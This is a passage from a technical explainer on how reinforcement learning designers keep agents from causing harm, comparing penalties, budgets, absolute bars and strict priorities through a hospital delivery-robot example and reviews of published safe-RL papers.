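Li and colleagues report that harm falls by about 70% when β is above 3, with a comparable outcome. In their figures, harm falls by 58% to 76% at the two higher settings, and the outcome is 13% to 19% lower than when the policy ignores harm. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a unit of outcome means to a patient. The harm rate of the policy that ignores harm is identical at all three values of ρ, although the formula makes it depend on ρ. The test therefore seems to show how the guess affects the policy the agent learns, but not how it affects the measurement of harm.

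The method also compares only immediate outcomes. If a drug helps this month but damages the liver next year, this month's harm rate does not include the damage. Stepwise inaction had the same weakness until researchers added simulated futures, and a designer would need a similar correction before relying on the harm rate for treatments with late effects.

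## Choosing between a penalty, a budget and an absolute bar

After deciding which states are bad, the designer must also decide how much of its task the agent should give up to avoid them. So far, the delivery robot has received a penalty of 100 for each person injured. The hospital could instead cap the risk of injury, forbid any risk, or have the robot put avoiding injuries first and deliveries second. In the table, G is the return from deliveries and steps, N is the number of people injured in an episode, E is an expected value and P is a probability.

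| Form | The agent looks for the policy with the highest |
|---|---|
| Penalty | E[G − cN] |
| Budget | E[G] among policies with E[N] ≤ d |
| Absolute bar | E[G] among policies with P(N > 0) = 0 |
| Strict priority | E[G] among policies with the lowest possible E[N] |

With a penalty of c per injury, the robot can accept an injury in exchange for deliveries worth more than c. With a budget, it can trade injuries for deliveries at any rate, as long as the expected number of injuries does not exceed d. An absolute bar rules out every trade. A strict priority rules out trading injuries for deliveries but still lets the robot accept one injury to avoid two.

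| Form | Ordinary trip | Runaway cart | One bystander or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | Long corridor | Blocks the cart | Knocks down the one |
| Budget of 0.05 | Mixes the two corridors | No solution | No solution |
| Absolute bar | Parks | No solution | No solution |
| Strict priority | Parks | Blocks the cart | Knocks down the one |

On an ordinary trip, the bar and the strict priority both keep the robot parked, because even the long corridor has a risk of 0.01. They differ in the other two cases, where every choice puts someone at risk. The budget has no solution in those cases either. With a cart rolling, the lowest risk the robot can reach is 0.1, twice the limit.

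### A budget for the delivery robot

Researchers call a Markov decision process with limits on one or more expected costs a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose the hospital limits the expected number of injuries to 0.05 per trip. Always taking the short corridor breaks the limit, and always taking the long one uses only a fifth of it. If the robot takes the short corridor with probability p and the long one otherwise, the limit requires:

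0.1p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05

So p can be at most 0.04/0.09, or 4/9. The expected return is then 3.9 + 3.1 × 4/9, or about 5.28. Mixing the short corridor with parking would earn only 3.5.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent never needs to choose at random, because some policy with a fixed action in each state is at least as good as any other. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is not always true under constraints. If the hospital required a fixed choice, the robot would take the long corridor every time and earn 3.9.

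Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, exclude random policies from their method, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. A patient injured in the short corridor might ask why the robot went that way, and the only answer would be that a random number came up. The hospital could avoid the randomness with a fixed rota that sends the robot down the short corridor on four trips in every nine. The average risk would be the same, but patients would still face a risk of 0.1 on those four trips. The randomness is therefore a smaller problem than the budget limiting only the average risk.

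### The Lagrange multiplier

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty. The designer writes the Lagrangian:

L = E[G] − λ(E[N] − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ cannot be negative. The agent chooses its policy to maximise L, and the algorithm chooses λ to minimise that maximum. When λ is fixed, λd is constant, so the agent is maximising its return with a penalty of λ for each injury.

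The right λ for the delivery robot is the penalty at which it is indifferent between the two corridors. If λ is any lower, the robot always takes the short corridor and breaks the limit. If λ is slightly higher, it always takes the long one and leaves most of the budget unused. A mixture can be the best policy only if both corridors have the same value:

7 − 0.1λ = 3.9 − 0.01λ

This gives λ = 3.1/0.09, or about 34.4. The multiplier is also the rate at which the robot's return rises as the limit is loosened slightly. If the hospital raised the limit by 0.01, the robot could take the short corridor on an additional one-ninth of its trips, which would add 34.4 × 0.01, or about 0.34, to its return.

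A hospital can use this number to check its budget. With a limit of 0.05, the robot will, at the margin, sacrifice no more than 34.4 units of return to prevent an injury, less than the reward for four deliveries. A hospital that thinks preventing an injury is worth more than that would need a lower limit.

A fixed penalty of 34.4 does not reproduce the budget, however. At that price every mixture of the two corridors is equally good, including always taking the short one, so the robot also needs the limit itself to settle on 4/9. This causes trouble in training, where the algorithm usually finds the multiplier by repeated adjustment:

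λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[N] − d))

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Suppose the robot switches to the best corridor after every adjustment. Its risk is 0.05 over the limit in the short corridor and 0.04 under in the long one. The multiplier therefore stays near 34.4, with the robot in the short corridor for 4/9 of the adjustments. Its average risk over training equals the limit, but its risk when training stops is either 0.1 or 0.01. To keep the mixture, the designer needs an algorithm that learns random policies, such as the one Roy and colleagues use.

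### Harm within the limit

A budget gives the robot no reason to reduce injuries below the limit. Over 1,000 trips, it injures about 50 people with the budget of 0.05, compared with about 10 with a penalty of 100. The hospital can use both a penalty and a budget. Any penalty between 34.4 and 390 makes the robot take the long corridor on ordinary trips, and the budget is then only a backstop.

An average over many episodes is also a poor guide to any one of them. Suppose an episode is a day of 20 trips and the hospital limits expected injuries to 1 a day. If the robot chooses its corridor at random on each trip, as before, it meets this limit exactly. Nobody is injured on about 36% of days, but two or more people are injured on about 26%. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of limit. The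 next table applies them to the robot's day, with D as the number of injuries in one day.

| Kind of limit | Formula | The robot's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[D] ≤ 1 | 1 |
| Chance of going over | P(D > 1) ≤ α | 0.26 |
| Average excess | E[max(D − 1, 0)] ≤ β | 0.36 |
| Worst case | D ≤ 1 every day | Up to 20 |

Jiang and colleagues enforce limits on single episodes by adding the cost so far to the state, much as the extra bit recorded whether the robot had struck someone. The agent then receives a penalty only in episodes that exceed the limit, equal to λ times the episode's total cost. As λ grows without bound, this becomes a worst-case limit.

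This can lead the agent to use up whatever allowance is left. If nobody has been injured before the last trip of the day, one injury would not take the robot over the limit, so it takes the short corridor, where the risk to a patient is ten times that in the long corridor. The hospital can prevent this by adding an ordinary penalty for every injury.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method with a small problem that has an average cost limit of 4. Two routes each earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The agent has to take each route at least a tenth of the time. With an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, λ had to reach 2.6 before the agent met the limit. With a penalty only for routes that exceed the limit, 1.1 was enough. They present the lower figure as an advantage, but both methods led to the same policy, with a return of 4. Taking the third route half the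 time would earn 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 4. Both penalties therefore pushed the agent past the best mixture, as a fixed penalty does for the delivery robot.

### Forbidden states and duties in a linear programme

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a solver can find the best policy under a budget or a bar directly. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), do this with a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Its unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The programme maximises the total reward:

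Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

Every μ(s, a) has to be at least zero, and the flow into each state has to match the flow out of it:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a)

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The designer then adds a moral constraint. For a set of forbidden states, it is:

T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f

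Under an absolute bar, the agent never takes an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. The designer can instead set a budget by listing duties, assigning a penalty for neglecting each one, and requiring the expected total of these penalties to stay within a tolerance τ. If the delivery robot's choice of corridor is a single action, the occupancy measures are the probabilities of choosing each corridor, and the programme returns 4/9 for the short corridor and 5/9 for the long one.

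Svegliato and colleagues also describe turning the solution into a fixed policy by taking the action with the largest occupancy measure in each state. With a budget, this can push the risk over the limit. For example, at a limit of 0.06, the robot should take the short corridor with probability 5/9. The fixed policy would always take it, which would raise the risk to 0.1.

The linear programme accounts for the whole future, whereas an "ethical governor" is a program that checks only the agent's next action. Neufeld (2022) gives the example of a car that must not enter private property. A car that is stopped only at the gate has to turn back, while one that plans ahead takes another road from the start. The linear programme also keeps the agent out of irrecoverable states without a separate list of them, because any policy that visits one gives a forbidden transition a positive occupancy.

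### The price of morality

A moral constraint usually lowers the return. Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest amount, across all states, by which the constraint lowers the value of the best policy. Measured from the start of a trip, the delivery robot's budget of 0.05 lowers this value from 7 to 5.28, a loss of about a quarter. An absolute bar on injuries lowers it to 0.

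The loss in reward was measured in simulations of a self-driving car in a small city. The car could drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it, and each road had heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2. The reward was based on journey time, so the percentages below show roughly how much longer each journey took.

| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
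| Never above the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also never at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |

The car had two duties, to drive carefully and to drive smoothly. Going slowly when few pedestrians were about counted as neglecting the second. With a tolerance of 9, the car drove carefully on most of the journey shown but used its allowance on the first road. It drove there at the speed limit in heavy pedestrian traffic and sometimes above it in light traffic, so pedestrians on that road bore the risk that the tolerance allowed.

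The absolute bars worked here because they applied to the car's own speed, which it fully controls. If hitting a pedestrian had been the forbidden state, and every road had some small chance of it, the car could never have set off. An absolute bar is therefore more practical for a state that makes harm likely and that the agent can always avoid than for the harm itself. The hospital could forbid its robot to move at full speed within 4 cells of a patient if the robot can always detect patients in time to slow down.

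Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car in two ways, by defining duties and a tolerance and by changing the reward function. The car was to commit a minor violation, such as speeding in light pedestrian traffic, at most once on average, and never to speed in heavy traffic. All the policies made with duties and a tolerance met these requirements and were the best possible, with exactly one violation on average. Most of the policies made by changing the reward function broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. Defining duties and a tolerance took the experts 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the reward function.

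The study's instructions favoured the first method, because "at most once on average" is already a budget. Experts using that method could enter the limit almost as written, while those changing the reward had to find a penalty that produced it. If the instructions had said that a minor violation was worth ten seconds of driving, changing the reward would probably have been easier. The result is still useful because safety requirements are often stated as maximum rates, but seven people is a very small sample.

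### When an absolute bar has no solution

Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies its moral constraint. They advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications, and perhaps to change the model or the constraint if that is safe. This is reasonable advice before deployment, but it doesn't help a robot that meets a runaway cart and has to act at once.

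Kolker and colleagues make the same criticism of this framework, and their test case illustrates it. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can either wait for his next delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.84. If he takes the insulin, at least one of them dies with probability 0.4. A bar on deaths excludes both options, although the second is less dangerous. Kolker and colleagues' method always returns a policy, because it picks the one least likely to lead to an outcome the agent could be faulted for not avoiding.

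A bar can also fail because of how the designer estimates probabilities. Statistical models often give every outcome at least a tiny probability, and a bar rules out a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad state as firmly as a one-in-two chance, so it can leave the agent with no permitted policy. Rounding small probabilities down to zero makes a solution possible again, but the bar is then a budget with an unstated limit.

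Svegliato and colleagues' definition of an absolute bar requires a safe action in every state, including states the agent never visits. If the model contains a single state in which the robot is about to hit a patient whatever it does, no policy satisfies the definition. Their linear programme is more lenient, because its constraint has no effect in states with zero occupancy measure, which are those the policy never visits. The robot only has to stay out of the state where it can't avoid the patient, which is presumably what the designer wants.

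A fallback solves the problem more generally. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 for how acceptable its consequences are to the people affected. The agent may choose freely among actions that score at least 0.5. If there are none, it must choose from those with the highest score. The rule is an absolute bar unless every action would break it, in which case it becomes a strict priority. A delivery robot with this rule would block the cart.

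### The case against adding violations to the reward

Svegliato and colleagues object to putting task and ethics in one reward function because small changes to it can cause large changes in behaviour. For example, raising the delivery robot's penalty from 34 to 35 moves it from the short corridor to the long one and cuts injuries by nine tenths, but raising the penalty further, up to 389, changes nothing. With a budget, the robot's behaviour changes gradually with the limit. Svegliato and colleagues also argue that a single function combines things that have no common measure, but a tolerance that covers several duties has the same defect, since it adds together the penalties for neglecting them.

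Another objection to penalties applies when rewards have no upper limit. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advises against handling violations with a penalty because a large enough reward could make a violation worthwhile. Balogh calculates this for an agent that can either help someone, for a reward of 3, or continue its own task and cause harm. With a penalty of c, the agent chooses the harmful option once its own task is worth more than 3 + c. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 only raises this threshold from 13 to 1,003.

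Balogh proves that if the agent's values lie between −M and M, a fixed penalty greater than 2M on forbidden actions always works. For the delivery robot, 2M corresponds to the difference of 14 between its best and worst episodes. The proof assumes that the software has already classed each action as permitted or forbidden, so it does not cover a penalty on an injury that follows an action one time in a hundred.

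A single number can still express a priority. Balogh also describes a formula that maps the values of permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2 and those of forbidden actions into the range from 0 to 1. Permitted actions then always score higher than forbidden ones, and the agent's preferences among permitted actions keep their order. A fixed penalty can fail because the value it is subtracted from can grow without limit.

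### Two value functions in the Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's design, called π-NoCCHIO, keeps reward and violations separate. After each action, a "judge" examines the state the agent has reached and weighs arguments from models of several interested parties to decide which norms the agent has violated. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. A taxi company's model includes an argument for exempting taxis, and the police model includes an argument against that exemption if there is a parking space nearby.

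The judge sends the agent −1 for each violation. The agent learns two value functions from experience. Q_R estimates the future reward after each action, and Q_V estimates the future violations. The designer keeps these estimates separate so that a higher reward cannot hide an expected violation.

Alcaraz recommends not discounting Q_V when episodes have a fixed end, so that later violations count as much as immediate ones.

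Separating the two functions still leaves a trade-off, because violations of different norms have to be compared. In the simplest version, they all count equally. Alcaraz suggests either weighting the norms, so that enough minor violations outweigh a serious one, or ranking them, so that they never do. For a hospital robot, this choice again determines whether nineteen bruises can count as worse than a broken hip.

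### When weights and priorities agree

Alcaraz's agent builds on earlier work by Neufeld, who compared the two ways of using separate value functions. In Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a theorem prover checks each action against a set of norms, and the agent receives a fixed penalty if the action is forbidden. One agent maximises a weighted sum of the two values, Q_R + wQ_V. The other uses a thresholded lexicographic method. "Lexicographic" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. This agent keeps the actions with the highest value of:

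min(Q_V(s, a), C)

It then picks the option with the highest Q_R. With the threshold C at 0, this gives safety strict priority. With C at −0.05 and a value of −1 for each injury, the delivery robot treats the long corridor and parking as equally safe, and takes the long corridor for a return of 3.9. It earns less than it would with a budget of 0.05, because it does not mix the corridors. But if a cart is rolling and no option meets the threshold, the robot still picks the safest option and blocks the cart.

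Neufeld tested both agents, with C set to 0, on a small version of the video game Pac-Man. The player wins by eating all the food and can earn 200 extra points by eating a ghost, but only after swallowing a power pellet. A norm required the player to be "benevolent", and eating a ghost counted as a breach. In some tests, a supervisor also blocked forbidden moves whenever a permitted one was available.

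| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Strict priority | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Weighted sum, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Strict priority, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The two methods gave identical results, so they seem to have found the same policy. That policy was probably not optimal, although Neufeld concludes that it was. An agent that put the norm first could have avoided the power pellet and so eaten no ghosts. The supervisor also reduced violations almost to zero while raising the score, so the agents had not learned the best way to comply.

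In theory, the two methods agree on any finite problem if the weight is large enough. Such a problem has only finitely many fixed policies, so there is a smallest gap between the fewest expected violations and the next fewest, and a large enough weight makes that gap outweigh any difference in reward. For the delivery robot, both methods park it once the weight exceeds 390. This is compatible with the objection about unlimited rewards, because no single weight is large enough for every problem. The designer has to revise the weight if the rewards grow, whereas a strict priority can stay as it is.

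Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies have the fewest violations. The size therefore doesn't matter when avoiding violations has strict priority, but it does matter in a weighted sum, where halving the penalty has the same effect as halving the weight.

The methods produced different results in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agents had to estimate values from a few features of the game. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. The strict-priority agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate the norm. A strict priority puts avoiding even a remote chance of a violation ahead of the task, so it works only if the agent can do its job with no avoidable risk or the designer sets a risk threshold above zero.

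### Setting rates instead of weights

Roy and colleagues tested whether designers find it easier to set limits than weights. Their game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They first tried penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

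| Requirements | Combinations tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

They then replaced the weights with limits. Each cost was 1 if the character showed a given behaviour at a step and 0 otherwise, so its average was the proportion of steps with that behaviour. The designer could enter a limit such as "1% of the time in lava", and the algorithm adjusted the multipliers during training. Agents given one requirement at a time met each limit and reached the goal.

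When given five requirements at once, the agent met all of them but stopped doing the task. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and it then met all six. The method also worked with four behavioural requirements in a larger, more realistic game world, although training took up to 50 million steps.

The comparison somewhat overstates how hard it is to choose weights. A grid of seven values is coarse, and an algorithm that adjusts its multipliers is also searching for weights. But it searches more efficiently, which helps in practice because the designer trains one agent instead of hundreds.

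A hospital would need to adapt two parts of this method. First, a limit on the proportion of steps that cause injury can reward delay. The short corridor has a 0.1 chance of injury over 2 steps, an average of 5% per step. The robot could reduce this average to 1% by waiting for 8 steps before setting off, but the patient would be no safer, so the hospital should count injuries per trip instead. Second, the hospital should be careful with a success requirement, which gives deliveries the same status as safety. If it required zero risk of injury and 90% of deliveries to succeed, no policy would meet these requirements, and the algorithm would keep raising both multipliers without determining which one to relax.

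## Setting the size of the penalty

With a penalty of c for each injury, the delivery robot's expected return is 7 − 0.1c in the short corridor, 3.9 − 0.01c in the long one and 0 if it parks. The short corridor has the highest return when c is 0, but its return falls ten times as fast as the long corridor's as c rises. The two returns are equal when c is 3.1/0.09, or about 34.4, which is also the Lagrange multiplier for the hospital's budget. The long corridor is then best until its return reaches zero when c is 3.9/0.01, or 390, and the robot parks if c is any higher.

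| Penalty | Short corridor | Long corridor | Park | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3.7 | 0 | Short corridor |
| 100 | −3 | 2.9 | 0 | Long corridor |
| 500 | −43 | −1.1 | 0 | Park |

Each threshold is the return lost divided by the risk removed. Moving from the short corridor to the long one lowers the robot's return by 3.1 and its risk by 0.09. Parking lowers the return by another 3.9 but removes only the last 0.01 of risk, so it takes a much larger penalty to make the robot park.

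The thresholds change whenever the other rewards do. If the hospital raises the reward for a delivery from 10 to 20, the thresholds become 24.4 and 1,380. The first threshold falls because an injury now also makes the robot lose a more valuable delivery. If the hospital instead doubles the penalty for each step, the long corridor has a negative return even without a penalty for injuries. The robot then takes the short corridor for injury penalties up to 50 and parks for larger ones, so a penalty of 100 no longer makes it take the long corridor.

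Sometimes the robot won't take the intermediate option at any penalty. Suppose the risk in the long corridor is 0.06, which lowers its return before penalties to 3.4. The robot then takes the short corridor if the penalty is below 70 and parks if it is above 70. At 70, the short corridor and parking both return 0, while the long corridor returns −0.8. With these rewards, the long corridor is the best choice at some penalty only if its risk is below 0.05. If the risk is higher, a hospital that wants the robot to use the long corridor would have to ban the short one or change the rewards.

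### A bound for predictable environments

We could easily calculate these thresholds because we know the risk and return of every route. Thomas and colleagues derive a large enough penalty from only the range of the ordinary rewards, the discount factor γ and the horizon H within which any irrecoverable state leads to a bad one. As before, the result of each action is certain, and an agent in a bad state receives −C at every step from then on.

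Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best receive r_max for H steps and −C from then on, so its discounted return is at most:

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay out of bad states forever. Even if it receives the smallest reward at every step, its return is at least:

r_min / (1 − γ)

The unsafe action is always worse if the first amount is below the second. Cancelling 1 − γ and rearranging gives:

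C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to be above about 0.106 per step if H is 10, and above 1.73 if H is 100. Because the agent receives the penalty at every step forever, 0.106 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 on entering the bad state. Discounted back to the moment of the unsafe action, that is 9.56, which equals the most the agent could have earned in the ten steps before entering the bad state.

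The bound grows exponentially with the horizon because discounting shrinks penalties that start later. At H = 500, C has to be above about 151 per step. For slow harms such as infections, this is another reason to penalise an earlier state.

The bound also depends on where the rewards lie. If they run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, C must exceed 1.106 at H = 10. The reward in the bad state must be below the lowest ordinary reward, or an agent that loses reward at every step might enter the bad state to escape those losses.

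In predictable environments, a larger penalty than necessary does no harm in theory. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that there is always a finite penalty large enough to make the best policy avoid failure wherever it can, while earning as much as any other policy that does so. Every larger penalty has the same effect. Policies that never fail never receive the penalty, so raising it does not change how they compare with one another. The paper adds that designers often cannot calculate the smallest penalty that works.

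A higher penalty changes the delivery robot's behaviour, but this does not contradict the result. The robot's only policy with no risk is to park, and it does park at a penalty of 500. The proof treats any risk as unacceptable, which rules out the long corridor whatever the penalty. A hospital that accepts some risk can't assume that a larger penalty is harmless.

Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to random outcomes, which they did not test. They call an action p-irrecoverable if the agent will reach a bad state with probability at least p whatever it does next. The extension assumes that any such action leads to a bad state within H steps with probability at least q. Their bound on C requires qγ^H to be greater than p, but they state that q cannot exceed p. If so, no penalty meets their conditions for rewards between 0 and 1. The extension can still work if there is a clear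 gap between dangerous and acceptable actions, because q can then be larger than p. The delivery robot's corridors have such a gap. With p at 0.05, the short corridor is p-irrecoverable and q is 0.1.

### Experiments with four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into a learning algorithm and tested it on a hopping robot, a running "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forwards and lost a little for effort. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright, because it would have rewarded safety indirectly.

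The algorithm trains several neural networks to predict what each action will do and uses them to simulate short sequences of steps. It also recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, so the designer does not have to choose the penalty by hand.

In five runs of each algorithm, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm matched or exceeded the returns of four other safe learning methods with a fraction of their violations. The other four had no predictive model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, C. A fairer test is to compare the algorithm with a version that sets C to 0. That version learned about as fast but had more violations. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

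The proof does not cover the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested. To allow for prediction errors, the agent in the proof assumes it will reach the worst next state possible under its model. In the experiments, the algorithm averaged over the networks' predictions instead. They found that averaging worked better, probably because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

### The Minmax penalty

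A designer may want one penalty that works for any task. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe, whatever the task rewards. A policy is safe in this sense if it has the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state, so the definition also applies when outcomes are random. The theory covers only bad states that end the episode.

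The penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps that a policy can take to finish an episode. The controllability, K (written C in the original), is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of a bad ending, ignoring changes that make no difference. An early version of the theory gave the penalty as:

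(R_max − R_min) × D / K

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest task rewards for one step. At best, a riskier policy receives R_max at every step while the safer one receives R_min, so it gains at most (R_max − R_min) × D. It also raises the probability of a bad ending by at least K, which reduces the agent's expected reward by at least K times the penalty. If the penalty is larger than the value given by the formula, this loss always exceeds the gain.

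Suppose the delivery robot has to take one of the two corridors. Its reward for a step ranges from −1 to 9, since it loses 1 on every step and earns 10 on the last step of a delivery. D is 6 and K is 0.1 − 0.01, or 0.09. The formula gives 10 × 6/0.09, or about 667, which is more than 19 times the 34.4 that is enough for this robot.

Part of the excess arises because the penalty has to work for every task reward in the range. If each step earned 9 in the short corridor and −1 in the long one, the short route would earn 18 in total and the long route −6. A penalty of 24/0.09, or about 267, would be enough to make the robot take the long corridor, and no other rewards in the range would require a larger one. The rest of the excess arises because the formula uses 6 steps for both routes, although the short corridor takes only 2.

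A guarantee that holds for every task reward does not depend on how much the actual task is worth. If parking carries no negative reward, a penalty of 667 lowers the return of the long corridor to about −2.8, so the robot parks. Adding parking to the options also changes K to 0.01, the difference between parking and the long corridor, and the formula then gives 6,000. This is consistent with the definition, since parking has the lowest probability of injury. But a hospital willing to accept one injury in a hundred trips wants a policy that the guarantee is designed to exclude.

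### Whether a smaller penalty is always unsafe

The early version of the theorem also included a converse, that any penalty below the formula's figure would make the best policy unsafe for every task reward. The delivery robot is a counterexample. With no option to park and a penalty of 100, it takes the long corridor, the safest policy available. A weaker converse, that at any such penalty some task reward would make the robot take the riskier route, also fails. At a penalty of 300, less than half the formula's figure of 667, the robot takes the long corridor under every task reward in the range.

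Nangue Tasse and colleagues had dropped the exact formula by 2024. They now give upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty and prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. The counterexample does not affect the more useful half of the original theorem, that a penalty above the formula's value is large enough.

The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), presents a practical rule. The agent keeps track of the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. A state's value is the return the agent expects from that state onwards. The rule has no settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

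The rule can set too small a penalty. The delivery robot's highest value is about 8.9, just before the last step of the long corridor. If its estimates start at 0 and are otherwise accurate, the penalty is at most about 9, so the robot takes the short corridor. Errors during learning could widen the difference, but not necessarily to 34.4. The rule leaves out K, so it is weakest where the safer choice lowers the risk only slightly. The rule can also set too large a penalty. In a state where injury is certain, the value falls by as much as the penalty rises, which widens the difference and raises the penalty again.

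### Tests of the Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues showed the effect of the penalty's size in a chain walk, a small problem whose states form a chain. The best policy reached bad states more often when the penalty was too small, and learning took more steps when it was too large.

They then tested the practical rule in a gridworld where the agent had to reach a goal without entering lava. At each step, the agent had some chance of slipping and making a random move. Without slips, it learned a fairly small penalty, took the short route and consistently avoided the lava. As slips became more likely, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer route. It still failed more often, because it started next to the lava and could slip in before getting away.

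In a harder version of a Safety Gym task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and a collision ended the episode. The rule led to far fewer collisions than an ordinary learning algorithm or two constrained ones, but also lower returns. Robots trained with the other algorithms tended to head straight for the goal and collide. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the constrained algorithms' limit to zero, whereas earlier work often used a limit of 25. The test is therefore good evidence about minimising risk, but weak evidence about which method would best keep risk below a level the designer accepts.

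The rule also treats every bad state as equally bad. A designer who considers breaking a vase less serious than hitting a baby could multiply the penalty for breaking the vase by a smaller weight. The proof would then not cover breaking the vase, because that penalty could fall below the required amount.

### Calculating the smallest sufficient weight

If the designer has a complete model of the environment, an algorithm can calculate the smallest penalty that works for a particular task. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an individual reward for its task and an ethical reward, which penalises breaches of norms and adds a bonus for praiseworthy acts. The agent maximises:

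V₀ + wVₑ

V₀ and Vₑ are the expected returns from the individual and ethical rewards, and w is the weight on the ethical one. A policy counts as ethical if it scores as high as possible on both norms and praiseworthy acts. The algorithm looks for the smallest w above which every optimal policy is ethical and also earns as much individual reward as any ethical policy can. It has three steps:

1. Find all the policies that are optimal for some positive w. These form part of what mathematicians call a convex hull.
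2. From these, select the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical values.
3. Find the weight at which those two are equally good. At any larger weight, the policy with the highest ethical value is the best.

If the agent can start in several states, the weight has to be large enough for all of them.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate this with the Public Civility Game, in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. Its ethical reward is 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin and −10 for throwing it at another agent. With γ at 0.7, three policies are optimal for some weight:

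| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | Below 0.52 |
| Avoids the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The third policy is better than the second when 0.59 + 2.4w > 1.43 + 1.2w, so w must be above 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent learned to use the bin, and its values settled at 0.59 and 2.4 within 1,500 episodes.

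With an ethical reward of −1 for each injury, the method reproduces the two thresholds for the delivery robot. If parking is an option, it has the highest ethical value and the long corridor the second highest, so the weight has to be above 390. If the robot must choose a corridor, the weight has to be above 34.4. The designer therefore has to decide whether doing nothing is an acceptable way to behave ethically before the algorithm can return a useful number.

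The first step of the algorithm matters when the long corridor's risk is 0.06. No weight makes the long corridor optimal in this case, so the first step removes it, and comparing parking with the short corridor gives the correct weight of 70. Comparing parking only with the long corridor would give 3.4/0.06, or about 57. That is too low, because at a weight of 60 the robot still takes the short corridor, for a return of 1.

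The guarantee holds only if at least one policy gets the highest possible score on both norms and praiseworthy acts. Suppose the hospital forbids the robot from using the short corridor but also rewards it for blocking a runaway cart there. No policy can get the highest score on both, so none counts as ethical. The agent will still find a policy, but the proof doesn't cover it. The method also has to solve for a whole set of policies rather than one, and the demonstration covers only a very small game.

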